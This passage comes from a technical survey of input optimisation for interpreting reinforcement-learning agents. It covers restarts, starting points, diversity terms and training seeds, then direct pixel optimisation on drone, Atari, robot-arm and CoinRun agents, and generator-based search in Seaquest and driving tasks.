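The spread of an input's final values across restarts is still not a reliable measure of its importance. Over many successful runs, the final value of b, the light level, has a standard deviation of about 0.58. The final value of a, the slope, has a standard deviation of 0.99, because it ends at 1 in four-sevenths of the runs and at −1 in the rest. A summary that treated scattered inputs as unimportant would rank the slope below the light level, although only the slope matters. An input that matters can also have a range of equally good values. If the rover slowed down less in near-darkness but treated all brighter conditions alike, b would matter, but its final values would still be scattered across most of its range.

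The researcher should therefore group the final observations before measuring their spread. Within the group at a = −1, the slope a is constant and the light level b varies freely. Comparing each input's starting and final values also helps. In all ten runs b finishes exactly where it began, while a moves in every run that doesn't stall. However, a weakly weighted input may also barely move in a short search, so the researcher should finally vary one input directly while holding the other fixed. The margin stays at 1.8 for every light level when a is fixed at −1, but when b is fixed it falls to zero on gentle slopes and rises again on climbs.

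### Which starting point suits which question?

The proportions in the rover example depend on the uniform draw as well as on the policy. If the rover spends 80 per cent of its time on gentle slopes, 80 per cent of searches from randomly chosen rollout observations will stall. The most common starting points suit different questions:

| Start | Question it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | What can drive the output anywhere in the permitted set? | Ignored inputs keep arbitrary values |
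| All zeros | Which change from one fixed reference raises the output fastest? | One start gives at most one answer |
| Average observation | What would change the output from typical conditions? | The average may be a state that never occurs |
| Rollout observations | What would change the output in situations the agent meets? | Covers only what the agent's behaviour produced |

The meaning of zero depends on how the software prepares the observation. In raw cart-pole units, zero is a balanced pole on a stationary cart, but if the policy standardises its inputs, zero in the standardised units is the average observation. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, zero is a black screen. A 2021 tutorial, *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, uses both random pixels and a black image as starting points for image classifiers, but it doesn't compare them on the same network unit.

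For the rover, zero and the average input both fail as starting points. A search that starts at a = 0 never moves, because that point lies in the flat region. If the rover meets climbs and descents equally often, its average slope is also zero, even if it is almost never on level ground.

Rollout observations are usually the best starting points for studying an agent's behaviour, particularly if the researcher deliberately includes both rare and common situations. They also make an input that the policy ignores easier to interpret, because the search leaves it at a value that at least occurred alongside the other inputs' starting values. With images, however, a search that starts from a real frame can easily produce an adversarial example.

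#### Why noise starts often agree

Published results on image networks suggest that random starts matter less than the rover example implies. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) report that Erhan and colleagues (2009) usually got the same final image from several random starts. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues say that different random starting images often lead to similar results, even though the problem can have many local maxima. The 2021 tutorial gives a small informal example. Its image for one unit was not identical to a published image of the same unit, but its author judged by eye that both showed the same feature.

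Agreement between results from different noise images is weaker evidence than it appears, because the images are very similar in overall brightness and large-scale structure. If each of the 28,224 values in an Atari observation is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its average brightness will almost always fall between 0.495 and 0.505. A hundred such starts therefore test only one kind of starting image, and none will be mostly black or have a large bright object on the left.

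### Searching for several answers on purpose

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues showed that one unit can respond to several distinct kinds of image that ordinary random starts don't reveal. They called these the unit's facets. A "grocery store" unit in an image classifier, for example, has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shopfront seen from the car park.

Multifaceted feature visualisation uses real examples to choose the starting points. For each class, it passes about 1,300 training images through the network and records the activity of 4,096 units in a late layer. It compresses these activations to two dimensions and divides the images into ten clusters. It then averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and starts one search from each average. The grocery store unit produced separate pictures of produce, a scene with a cashier and the outside of a shop. A "bell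 pepper" unit produced peppers of different colours, alone and in groups.

They also started searches from blends of two real images showing different facets, mixed in different proportions. The search usually settled on one facet instead of mixing them, as one would expect if each facet had its own local maximum. But it could also move away from the facet it started on. When they began with a stuffed pepper, the search produced a whole one. They suggested that a wider range of starting points might lead to whole peppers because whole peppers are more common in the training data, but also that the network might never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

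For some hidden units, the search reached the same result wherever it began. For one unit, starting images based on a white photocopier and a truck both led to something like a yellow dog. This is better evidence of a single dominant result than agreement between searches that start from noise, because the two starting images were very different.

The same procedure would suit a policy. The researcher would collect rollout observations in which the agent chose the target action, cluster them by hidden-layer activity and start one search from each cluster's average. For the rover, steep climbs and steep descents would probably form separate clusters, and both searches would begin outside the flat region where a search from the overall average gets stuck. The procedure would be harder to apply to Atari frames, because averaging them could erase small moving objects.

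Starting from averages of real examples also brings back the problem of ignored inputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that these starts gave more natural colours and backgrounds, and suggested that an average image puts the search closer to realistic pictures. But some of the improvement may be background from the starting image that the search left unchanged because the unit ignores it. The researcher also sets the number of clusters by hand, so producing ten pictures doesn't show that the unit has ten facets. Nguyen and colleagues left open how to find the true number.

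#### Diversity terms

Another approach optimises several inputs together and rewards them for being different. For two observations, the objective could be

f(o₁) + f(o₂) − λ·cos(o₁, o₂),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The number λ sets how much difference is worth relative to a higher score. For images, *Feature Visualization* compares patterns of activity inside the network instead of raw pixels. It multiplies the responses of each pair of filters, adds up the products over the whole image, and penalises similarity between the resulting tables.

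An ordinary search for one unit produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the search included a diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves. The unit seemed instead to respond mainly to fur texture. Recorded examples, including a spoon with a similar colour and texture, broadly supported this.

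A diversity term can also create meaningless differences. *Feature Visualization* warns that it can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. In the rover example, if two searches both begin on climbs and λ is 1, both still end at a = 1, but the diversity term pushes the light level to 1 in one search and −1 in the other. The two answers then differ greatly, but only in an input that the policy ignores, and neither search has found the steep descent.

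The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists other techniques, including adding noise at every step and activating a second unit alongside the first. To apply the second technique to an agent, one could search for observations that favour braking, first with a high predicted return and then with a low one. According to the survey, such techniques have had limited success and add settings of their own. The researcher still has to decide how different two results should be and how to measure the difference.

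### Restarts and training seeds

Restarting the search explores one policy more thoroughly, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had been trained again. Training also depends on a random seed, which usually sets the network's initial weights and can affect the experiences it learns from, so a new seed produces a different policy.

Two policies can behave identically but differ in which input features they are most sensitive to. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to imitate the same expert decisions, changing only the seed. They used formal verification to find networks that visited the same states and chose the same actions. Some of these networks still had different features ranked as most important by their saliency scores. The policies learned by imitation instead of from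 reward, and the study did not use input optimisation, but input optimisation depends on the same kind of gradient as saliency scores.

The rover makes the connection concrete. Suppose a second training seed swaps the two coefficients, so that the margin is

m = 3·max(0, a − 0.2) + 2·max(0, −a − 0.4).

The margin is positive for the same slopes as before, so a rover that always takes the higher-scoring action, and breaks ties the same way, behaves identically. But the margin is now 2.4 at the steepest climb and 1.2 at the steepest descent, so the best optimised input has moved from one end of the range to the other.

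Agents that learn from reward can also vary between training runs. Dai and colleagues found that the accuracy of their knot-untying policies changed by a few percentage points between training seeds. In Norton's experiments, the number of live units differed by as many as 7 out of 64 across three training runs of a Breakout agent with the same encoder, which could change how often a search stalls.

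Researchers need many restarts to support a claim about one trained policy, and they also need several separately trained policies if the claim is about what agents learn from a task. Twenty restarts on each of five policies give 100 optimised inputs but only five independent outcomes of training, so they should summarise the results for each policy before comparing policies. Using the same starting points for every policy makes it easier to attribute a difference between policies to training.

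### What to report

Readers can't tell from a single optimised input whether many starting points lead to it or only a few. A useful report includes the number of restarts, the method for drawing starting points, and the number of separately trained policies examined. It also includes the distribution of final scores as well as the best one, and a description of the groups of similar solutions, with how many runs reached each group and which inputs varied within it. For the rover, one could write: "Of 100 uniform starts, 41 ended at a = 1 with a margin of 1.6, 29 ended at a = −1 with a margin of 1.8, and 30 never moved. Final light levels covered the whole range in every group."

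Researchers should count failed runs separately and explain why they failed. A run can fail because the gradient is zero, because the search ran out of steps while the score was still rising, or because another action still scores highest at the final observation. Only the second kind of failure is likely to benefit from more steps. If a figure shows only some of the results, its caption should explain how the researcher chose them. Nguyen and colleagues state in 2016 that they hand-picked some of their images to show the variety of facets. That is reasonable for showing variety, but it can't show how often each facet appeared.

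## What happens when the pixels an agent sees are optimised directly?

Optimising the pixels an agent sees usually produces a picture that looks nothing like its game or camera view. Researchers have had some success with filters in early layers, but images that maximise an action or a value are mostly noise or blotches of strong colour. The few readable exceptions help explain why the method fails elsewhere.

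### A drone and some Atari games

Luo, Green and colleagues reported the most readable results in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018). Their simulated drone collected cubes scattered in front of it, using a camera image to choose between moving left, forward and right. They compared a policy that collected almost every cube, one with very little training, and a "broken" one that moved only forward and right.

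For each policy and each action, they searched for an image that maximised the probability of that action. They interpreted the good policy's three images as a cube blocking the left, middle or right of the view. The barely trained policy's images were noise for all three actions. For the broken policy, only the image for "right" made sense, while the image for "left" showed a weak response to something on the left.

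The barely trained policy is a useful control because it shows that the search doesn't produce cubes for a network that has learned nothing. The evidence is otherwise thin. Luo and colleagues show one image per action, and they judged the images by eye, knowing what the drone was supposed to look for. The task also suits the method unusually well, since a nearby cube fills a large part of the view and a crude blob on one side is enough to represent it. The paper's other pictures are saliency maps and a map that groups similar images, both made from real camera images.

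Recorded images are also easy to mistake for optimised ones in the Atari collection by Such and colleagues. The well-known submarine detector, for example, comes from recorded play. Such and colleagues optimised inputs only for DQN and Rainbow, a more sophisticated version of DQN, although their software could do the same for other agents. Ape-X, in the first row of the table, is another DQN variant.

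| What the picture seems to show | Agent and game | Source of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Ape-X, Seaquest | Recorded play |
| Screen edges; blinking objects | Rainbow, Seaquest | Recorded play |
| Edges, in the first layer | DQN and Rainbow, Seaquest | Optimised from noise |
| Object-like shapes, in the third layer | DQN and Rainbow, Seaquest and Pong | Optimised from noise |
| Traffic lanes, in a later layer | Rainbow, Freeway | Optimised from noise |
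| A submarine and the seabed, at the output | Rainbow, Seaquest | Optimised from noise |
| Nothing readable, at the output | DQN, Seaquest | Optimised from noise |

Rainbow predicts a probability for each of many possible levels of return, and the output that produced the readable image gives the probability of a low one. The image therefore shows what makes the network predict a low return, and does not represent a preferred action. Such and colleagues did not get a comparably readable image by maximising or minimising DQN's Q-values.

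They also adjusted some search settings by hand to make the third-layer images clearer, so the clarity partly reflects their choices. They used recorded play to help check what the images meant. One Rainbow unit's optimised image contained blinking objects, and in recordings the unit responded most when the submarine was blinking and about to run out of oxygen. Another unit's image was unclear until recordings showed that the unit responded most when the submarine was close to the surface.

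### An Atari agent that resisted every regulariser

The settings that Such and colleagues adjusted belong to regularisers, which are penalties or transformations that steer the search away from implausible images. The most common ones are:

- Jitter shifts the image by a few pixels between steps, so a pattern has to work in slightly different positions. Random scaling and rotation do the same for size and angle.
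- Blurring removes fine detail from the image or from each update.
- A total-variation penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. If it adds up the absolute differences along a row, the pixels 0, 1, 0, 1 cost 3 while 0, 0, 1, 1 cost only 1.
- An L1 penalty pushes a pixel towards zero unless it contributes enough to the objective.

In April 2019, Rupprecht and colleagues applied most of these to a DQN agent. They tried total variation, blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping, as well as a published update rule designed for visualising image networks. Each time they got a fooling example, an image that scores highly for the chosen output but looks nothing like a screen from the game.

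They concluded that the usual techniques cannot be applied directly to reinforcement-learning agents, because the features such agents learn are not complex enough to reconstruct a game screen. They then searched through a generator trained on game frames instead. Their failure is consistent with what Such and colleagues saw in DQN's outputs, but the conclusion is too broad, since the drone policy and the Rainbow output both gave images that people could interpret. Simple features also don't fully explain the failure, because the drone's policy probably relied on very simple features and its images were the clearest of all.

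### Robot arms with and without randomised visuals

Later in 2019, *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* compared agents trained with and without domain randomisation, which changes a simulator's appearance during training so that an agent can cope with the real world. Each agent controlled a simulated Fetch or Jaco arm and had to reach a red ball using a 64 by 64 colour camera image. For half of the agents, everything except the ball had new colours and textures at every time step. Half of each group also received readings of the arm's joints. With five training runs for each combination of arm, randomisation and joint readings, there were 40 agents.

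As described earlier, the search starts from random noise and takes 20 gradient steps of length 0.1, with a random rescaling, a shift and a blur before each step. For the value and policy images, the researchers also set the joint readings and the agent's memory to zero. Zeroing the memory has the drawback already noted. This choice doesn't affect the images for the convolutional layers, because neither input reaches those layers.

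The blurring has a large effect on the result. A camera-sized noise image typically lies a distance of 32 from uniform grey, but the gradient steps can move it by at most 2 in total, so the transformations have to remove the noise. If each blur has a standard deviation of one pixel, 20 of them reduce the noise to about 6 per cent of its original strength. The remaining noise has a size of about 2, which is as much as the gradient steps could have added.

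#### What the images showed

The first layer contained detectors for edges and colours. Agents trained on the standard visuals had simpler and more colourful patterns, while agents trained on randomised visuals had sharper, higher-contrast edges. Some second-layer patterns in the agents trained on randomised visuals resembled the red ball surrounded by blue-green. The images that maximised the value estimate or an action had larger-scale structure, but the researchers could not interpret most of it.

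Red dominated the value and policy images of Fetch agents trained on standard visuals, which suggests that these agents looked for anything red. A separate test partly supports this. When the researchers added a red cube, the success rate of these agents fell from 100 to 24 per cent if they had joint readings. Without joint readings, it fell only to 78 per cent. The randomised Fetch agents still succeeded at least 91 per cent of the time, although their second-layer patterns also resembled the red ball. So a red pattern in one layer is not enough to predict that an agent will chase any red object.

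One of the paper's interpretations shows how easily people can read meaning into an unclear image. The paper reports that only the first and third of the Fetch agent's actuators responded to strong visual inputs, and links them to the arm's rotating base and elbow. But according to the paper's description of Fetch, the agent's three outputs move the gripper along the x, y and z axes and do not control individual joints. The explanation may have been meant for Jaco, whose outputs do control joints.

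The researchers made these images only for the best agent from each of the eight training conditions, so a difference in style between two agents' images could come from the particular training run rather than the condition. They measured the filter weights of all 40 agents, and those measurements give firmer support for one of the differences, which is that randomised visuals led to filters with more spatial structure.

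#### A useful filter with an almost black image

The Jaco agent with joint readings and randomised visuals had the least informative images. Several of its first-layer filters looked dead. The optimised image for one first-layer filter was almost black, which could suggest that the filter did nothing. The second-layer filters did not seem to respond to any particular pattern.

The researchers tested this by ablation, setting the filter's output to zero and running the agent again. Its success rate fell from 81 to 72 per cent, or about 11 more misses over the 125 target positions used in the Jaco ablation tests. Over the full set of targets, agents of this type averaged 99 per cent on standard visuals and 90 per cent with added image noise, so it is unclear why the baseline here was only 81 per cent. Even so, the filter clearly affected the agent's behaviour, and the researchers concluded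 that activation maximisation cannot show how important a filter is.

Suppose, for example, that a filter outputs max(0, 0.5 − brightness). A black image gives the highest possible output, 0.5, so black is the correct result of the search. The filter is still useful, because the next layer can use its output to locate the dark parts of the view. In the real case, twenty steps of 0.1 cannot turn a camera-sized grey image black, so some of the darkness probably came from the transformations or from how the researchers displayed the image.

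An agent could perform well even when its images were uninformative. The type of agent that produced these images was the only one that could reliably reach the ball when the researchers made the arm invisible, succeeding 92 per cent of the time.

### CoinRun: four remedies that failed

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game designed to test how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The game generates each level from a numerical seed, so researchers can train an agent on as many different levels as they like.

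The most persistent published attempt to get direct optimisation working on a game comes from an in-depth 2020 analysis of a CoinRun agent, which Saulières includes in the survey of explainable reinforcement learning. The agent saw a single 64 by 64 colour image at a time. After about 2 billion time steps of training, it failed only about one level in 200.

They started from noise and maximised the activity of individual units. In the first layer, the images were comparable to those from an image classifier. In a deeper layer, where the classifier gave detailed patterns, the CoinRun agent gave only shapeless clouds of colour. The researchers then tried four kinds of remedy:

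- **Stronger or weaker transformations.** They increased and decreased the jitter. They considered rotation and scaling less suitable, because objects in CoinRun don't appear at different angles or sizes.
- **A penalty on extreme colours.** The images tended to contain pure black, white, red and other colours at the limits of the range. Penalising strong first-layer activity shrank these areas but did not otherwise help.
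- **Different objectives.** One alternative rewarded the image for exaggerating the network's response to a reference image. Another maximised combinations of units instead of single units.
- **More varied training images.** They retrained the agent with randomly generated characters and objects, and also tried adding noise to the images. They briefly tried adversarial training as well, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it.

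None of these noticeably improved the images. Recorded frames showed that some channels in a middle layer responded to coins, obstacles and other objects, so the agent did have recognisable features. The search could not find an image that revealed them.

### Work since 2025

Several recent studies of image-based agents use observations from the environment. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents on CoinRun, using two saliency methods and a network that reconstructs frames. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) records 1,000 Atari episodes, reduces each observation to 16 learned features, and estimates how much each feature contributed to the agent's decisions. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) builds a more interpretable image-processing stage into the agent.

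Researchers still optimise pixels directly for image classifiers, as Zhu and Cangelosi do in the 2025 paper described earlier. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) uses the same basic method with a total-variation penalty, so each update raises a unit's activity and smooths the image.

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) helps to explain the earlier failures. It computes the gradients of an agent's value estimate and of its action's log-probability with respect to the pixels. Input optimisation follows the same gradients, but the paper evaluates them on observations from the game. For an image network called Impoola, the action gradient is concentrated on the agent, nearby enemies and projectiles. This gradient is negligible over about 72 per cent of the image at 64 by 64 pixels and 82 per cent at 112 by 112. The value gradient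 spreads across the whole observation, which may be one reason why images that maximise a value look diffuse.

The gradient can highlight sensible objects, such as enemies or projectiles, when the starting image contains them. A search that starts from noise has no such objects in its initial image, and the gradient there may have little to do with how the network responds during play.

### Why the images leave the game behind

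#### Training ignores most possible images

Training adjusts a policy's behaviour only on the observations it receives, which are a tiny fraction of the images the search can reach. Such and colleagues note that 1,024 bits of memory capture the full state of an Atari game, so a game can show at most 2^1,024 different screens. A single grey frame of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, allows 2^56,448 different images.

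A policy with two inputs shows what can happen on the remaining images. Suppose p and q are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, each between 0 and 1, and that they always belong to the same object, so p = q in every observation. Two policies have these action margins:

m₁ = p + q − 1

m₂ = 3p − q − 1

When p = q, both margins equal 2p − 1, so the policies behave identically in the game and earn the same reward. But when the search can change the pixels separately, it finds a different input for each policy. For m₁ it returns (1, 1), two bright pixels with a margin of 1. For m₂ it returns (1, 0), a bright pixel next to a dark one, which has a margin of 2 but never occurs in the game.

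Ordinary training won't remove this difference. Because p and q are always equal, each update changes their weights by the same amount. If the weights start at 2 and −2, training can raise them to 3 and −1, but the gap stays at 4. The preference for (1, 0) is left over from the random starting weights. Real images have many neighbouring pixels with nearly equal values, so a network can keep many such leftover preferences, and a search that adds them together produces speckle.

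A total-variation penalty can hide the problem. If the search subtracts λ|p − q| from m₂, any λ above 1 makes (1, 1) the optimal image. That image looks like part of the game, but the policy's weights are still 3 and −1.

#### Simple games reward shortcuts

The CoinRun researchers think the game can be solved without much visual ability. The game has only a few visual patterns, so an agent can recognise an object from a small group of pixels instead of its overall shape. These shortcuts work on game screens but can give unpredictable results on other images.

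Other results from the same work are consistent with this. In one hand-picked frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total attribution for the agent's value estimate. In another frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to appear beside a wall, and the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level rose from 95 to 98 per cent. The researchers concluded that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin.

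Other environments allow similar shortcuts. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied an agent that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The pixels in its observations cluster around four colours, one each for the walls, floor, mouse and cheese. An agent could therefore identify the cheese by colour alone, without learning its shape.

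Optimised images can show a shortcut clearly, as the drone's images did with "a large object on the left". They are harder to read when the shortcut depends on a few exact pixels, because the search can trigger it in many places without drawing a whole object.

#### Strided convolutions print a grid

To save computation, many image networks move each filter several pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. This can leave a regular pattern in the gradient. Suppose a filter is three pixels wide, has a weight of 1 on each pixel, and moves along a row two pixels at a time. Away from the ends of the row, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter and the pixels between them fall under only one. If every position is active, the gradient of the total response alternates between 1 and 2 along the row. The search therefore brightens alternate pixels faster, even though the filter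 weights its three pixels equally.

The domain-randomisation study attributes the fine patterns in its images to strided convolutions. Blurring, jitter and scaling reduced the patterns but did not remove them. But strided convolutions can't be the main reason for the failures. The CoinRun researchers designed their network to avoid such patterns, by pooling over adjacent areas that don't overlap, and still got clouds of colour. Direct optimisation also works much better on image classifiers, which often use strides too.

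### The diversity hypothesis

The CoinRun researchers proposed a more general explanation, the diversity hypothesis. It holds that people can usually make sense of a network's features at a given level of abstraction when the training data vary enough at that level, and not otherwise. These levels range from edges and colours, through objects, to the overall course of the game. An agent that sees only a few situations can memorise them, so it doesn't need general features. The researchers make a weaker claim about diverse training data, which they say often leads to interpretable features, but only if those features are also useful for the task.

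To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and measured how many unseen levels each agent could finish. Two researchers independently judged how interpretable eight features of each agent were, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table averages the results over the two agents trained on each set, and the last two columns also combine the two researchers' scores.

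| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99 per cent of the levels it had trained on, so the differences between agents appeared only on new levels. The features of an agent trained on 100 levels responded mainly to irrelevant background objects, and its value estimate rose smoothly through each level. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent had memorised how long each level lasted.

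The overall trend is strong, but the scoring was subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 9 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring was not completely blind, because a scorer could tell from a smooth value estimate that an agent had trained on few levels. They stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which may have biased the result. They describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

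The experiment also provides little direct evidence about optimised images, because the researchers judged the features using recorded frames and saliency. Direct optimisation failed even on their main agent, which trained on an unlimited supply of new levels. Those levels varied in layout but reused the same few visual patterns. The researchers therefore suggest that too little variety in the low-level visuals spoils the optimised images for every layer, because the gradient has to pass back through the early layers to reach the pixels.

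They tried randomly generating characters and objects, but this did not improve the images, which counts against the simplest version of this idea. They suggest that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires. If an agent can still succeed using a small group of pixels, more varied scenery does little to make it learn anything else.

The robot-arm results fit this revised version. Randomised colours and textures gave the early filters more structure, but the value and policy images remained mostly unreadable. The ball, the one object the agents had to find, stayed red throughout training. A stronger test would also vary the ball's colour, leaving its shape to identify it.

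## Does restricting the search to realistic states give more useful inputs?

Restricting the search usually produces images that people can recognise, which direct pixel optimisation rarely did. The most common method is to search only among images that a second network, the generator, has learned to produce. The realism then comes from the generator, so it is not evidence about the agent. A situation may also be missing from the results because the generator can't produce it. Searching over a simulator's own states avoids the generator's limits but can still miss situations.

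### Searching over codes

A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an observation. Researchers usually train it as half of an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses each recorded frame into a code and a decoder that tries to redraw the frame from that code. After training, the decoder serves as the generator. Input optimisation then adjusts the code c instead of the pixels, and looks for

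c* = the c for which f(g(c), w) − αR(c) is highest,

where g is the decoder, f is the chosen output of the policy with its weights w frozen, and R is a penalty on unusual codes with strength α. The decoder's weights also stay fixed. The gradient passes back through the policy to the pixels, as before, and then through the decoder to the code.

In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, p and q are always equal in the game, but the policy with margin m₂ = 3p − q − 1 gave its highest score to (1, 0), a bright pixel beside a dark one. A generator trained on the game's frames could set both pixels from a single number c, so that p = q = c. The margin then becomes 2c − 1, and the search ends at (1, 1), which occurs in the game.

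The margin of the other policy, m₁ = p + q − 1, also becomes 2c − 1, so the search can no longer distinguish the two policies. This doesn't matter for studying how they behave in the game, but it does if the camera might develop a dead pixel, because the policies would then respond differently.

### How to train a generator around an agent

Rupprecht and colleagues developed the best-known version of this method for agents and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. In the 2019 version, they recorded 10,000 frames while the trained agent played, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step. They used these frames to train a variational autoencoder (VAE) with a code of 100 numbers. The encoder gives each number in the code a mean and a standard deviation, and the decoder works from a random draw from those distributions. Training the VAE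 took about four hours on one graphics card.

Their training loss is the sum of three terms. The first is the squared difference between the original frame and the redrawn one, with each pixel weighted by its share of the agent's saliency map. Without this weighting, small objects barely affect the loss. Suppose the ball in Pong covers 4 of a frame's 7,056 pixels and differs from the background by 0.6. Leaving it out adds 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 to the loss, while an error of 0.02 in every other pixel adds 2.82. The generator can therefore reduce its loss more by perfecting the background than by drawing the ball. With the weighting, if the four ball pixels hold 40 per cent of the saliency, leaving out the ball adds 0.144 and the background error adds 0.00024.

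The second term penalises differences between the agent's outputs (Q-values, for a DQN) for the two frames. This encourages the generator to preserve details that affect the agent's response, including any that the saliency map misses.

The third term keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

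½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

which is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4.5 when μ = 3 and σ = 1. The total penalty is the sum over all 100 numbers. Without such a term, many codes would decode to unrealistic frames. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), which uses a generator to alter a given state until the agent favours another action, describes these as "holes" in the code space of a standard autoencoder. Rupprecht and colleagues use the same penalty as R during the search, so the search stays near codes that the decoder learned to handle.

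### Which way to push each target

The search by Rupprecht and colleagues minimises the sum of a target and the penalty, so any quantity that the researcher wants to raise needs a minus sign. The table lists the quantities, using a state with Q-values of 10, 9 and 2 as an example. The soft maximum is the weighted average described earlier. The soft minimum,

Σ q e^(−βq) / Σ e^(−βq),

gives more weight to smaller values instead. Both examples use β = 1.

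| State the researcher wants to find | Quantity | Example | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action looks very good | That action's Q-value | 10 for the first action | Raise |
| Even the best action looks bad | Soft maximum | 9.73 | Lower |
| Even the worst action looks good | Soft minimum | 2.01 | Raise |
| The choice of action matters most | Soft maximum minus soft minimum | 7.72 | Raise |
| A random action looks good, or bad | Sum of the Q-values | 21 | Raise, or lower |

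The formulas in the 2019 version have the correct signs for the first two rows, but the next two, taken literally, would produce the opposite of what the paper describes. Minimising the soft minimum finds states where at least one action looks very bad, and minimising the gap finds states where the choice of action hardly matters. The published images appear to match the intended directions, so the mistake is probably only in the notation. Reversing those two signs in a reimplementation would give the intended objectives.

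A large gap between the best and worst actions also doesn't always make a state critical. With Q-values of 10, 10, 10 and 2, the gap is 8, but the agent only has to avoid one obviously bad action.

Rupprecht and colleagues also applied the method to agents trained with ACKTR and A2C. These agents usually output action probabilities and a single value estimate, so the formulas need a substitute for Q-values. If the substitute is the action logits, a large gap between two logits shows that the agent strongly prefers one action to the other, but not that the choice has a large effect on its return.

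### Playing through the generator

Rupprecht and colleagues tested whether the generator preserves what the agent needs by having agents play from redrawn frames instead of real ones. They averaged each score over 20 runs.

| What the agent plays from | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Frames redrawn by a plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Frames redrawn with saliency weighting, without output matching | 4 | 98 | 28 |
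| Frames redrawn by the full model | 14 | 109 | 31 |

The extra terms matter in Pong. With a plain VAE, which mostly fails to capture the ball, the agent goes from winning comfortably to losing. Saliency weighting recovers about half of the lost points, and output matching recovers the rest. In Q*bert, however, the agent scores less than half its usual total even with the full model. The generator must be losing or distorting something the agent uses, so optimised images for this game are less trustworthy.

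Even a perfect score is limited evidence for two reasons. The test uses codes that the encoder produced from real frames, but the search can move to codes that no real frame would produce. The output-matching term also trains the generator through the agent's own gradients, which are also used to produce adversarial examples. In principle, the generator could learn to add faint patterns that trigger the correct Q-values without drawing the ball clearly. The Pong score shows that the agent can play from the redrawn frames, but not that people can see in them what the agent responds to.

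### Realistic images from an agent that learned little

Rupprecht and colleagues applied the method with the same settings to about 50 Atari games and showed four random samples for each. Many of the images are readable. In Kung Fu Master, for example, a search for critical states produced enemies approaching from both sides while the player's health was low.

The method also produced reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the DQN had failed to learn a meaningful policy. This is useful for testing the generator, but it means that a generator can produce a convincing game screen even when the agent has learned almost nothing. When Luo and colleagues instead optimised pixels directly, their barely trained drone policy gave only noise, which revealed how little it had learned.

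The generator also adds the colours in these images. The Atari agents receive grey frames, but Rupprecht and colleagues trained the generator to draw in colour and converted its output to grey before passing it to the agent. The colours make the images easier for people to read.

A simple baseline is to decode random codes without optimising them. If an object appears just as often in those images, its presence in the optimised images is weak evidence that the agent responds to it.

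### Low oxygen in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues maximised the Q-value of each action in turn and found that many samples showed low or very low oxygen. These samples appeared for every action, even though moving up is the only sensible one when oxygen is low. They suspected that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing, then watched several rollouts and found that it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions with enemies.

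The rollouts make this one of the more convincing results in the field. On their own, the optimised images suggest only that the estimated return stays high when the oxygen is low, since a high Q-value for "left" doesn't mean that the agent would move left.

Another possible explanation is that the generator often produces low-oxygen states because they are common in its training frames. Those frames come from the agent's play, and an agent that regularly suffocates will spend a lot of time with little oxygen. Comparing the samples with decoded random codes would show whether the search increased the share of low-oxygen states.

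Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could have found the flaw by examining the 10,000 training frames, but argue that reviewing a handful of generated samples is much easier. This comparison omits the simplest alternative, watching the agent play and recording how it dies. The generated images would be more valuable for a failure that ordinary play rarely shows.

### The missing pedestrians

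The driving experiments test for a more serious kind of failure. In the first, Rupprecht and colleagues trained an A2C agent to drive fast without swerving or hitting pedestrians. Its input contained a depth image, a greyscale image and a map of object types for each of eight time steps. When they searched for states in which the agent favoured braking, cars and people were most prominent in the results. But one sample showed an empty road, which they interpreted as a sign that the agent brakes unnecessarily.

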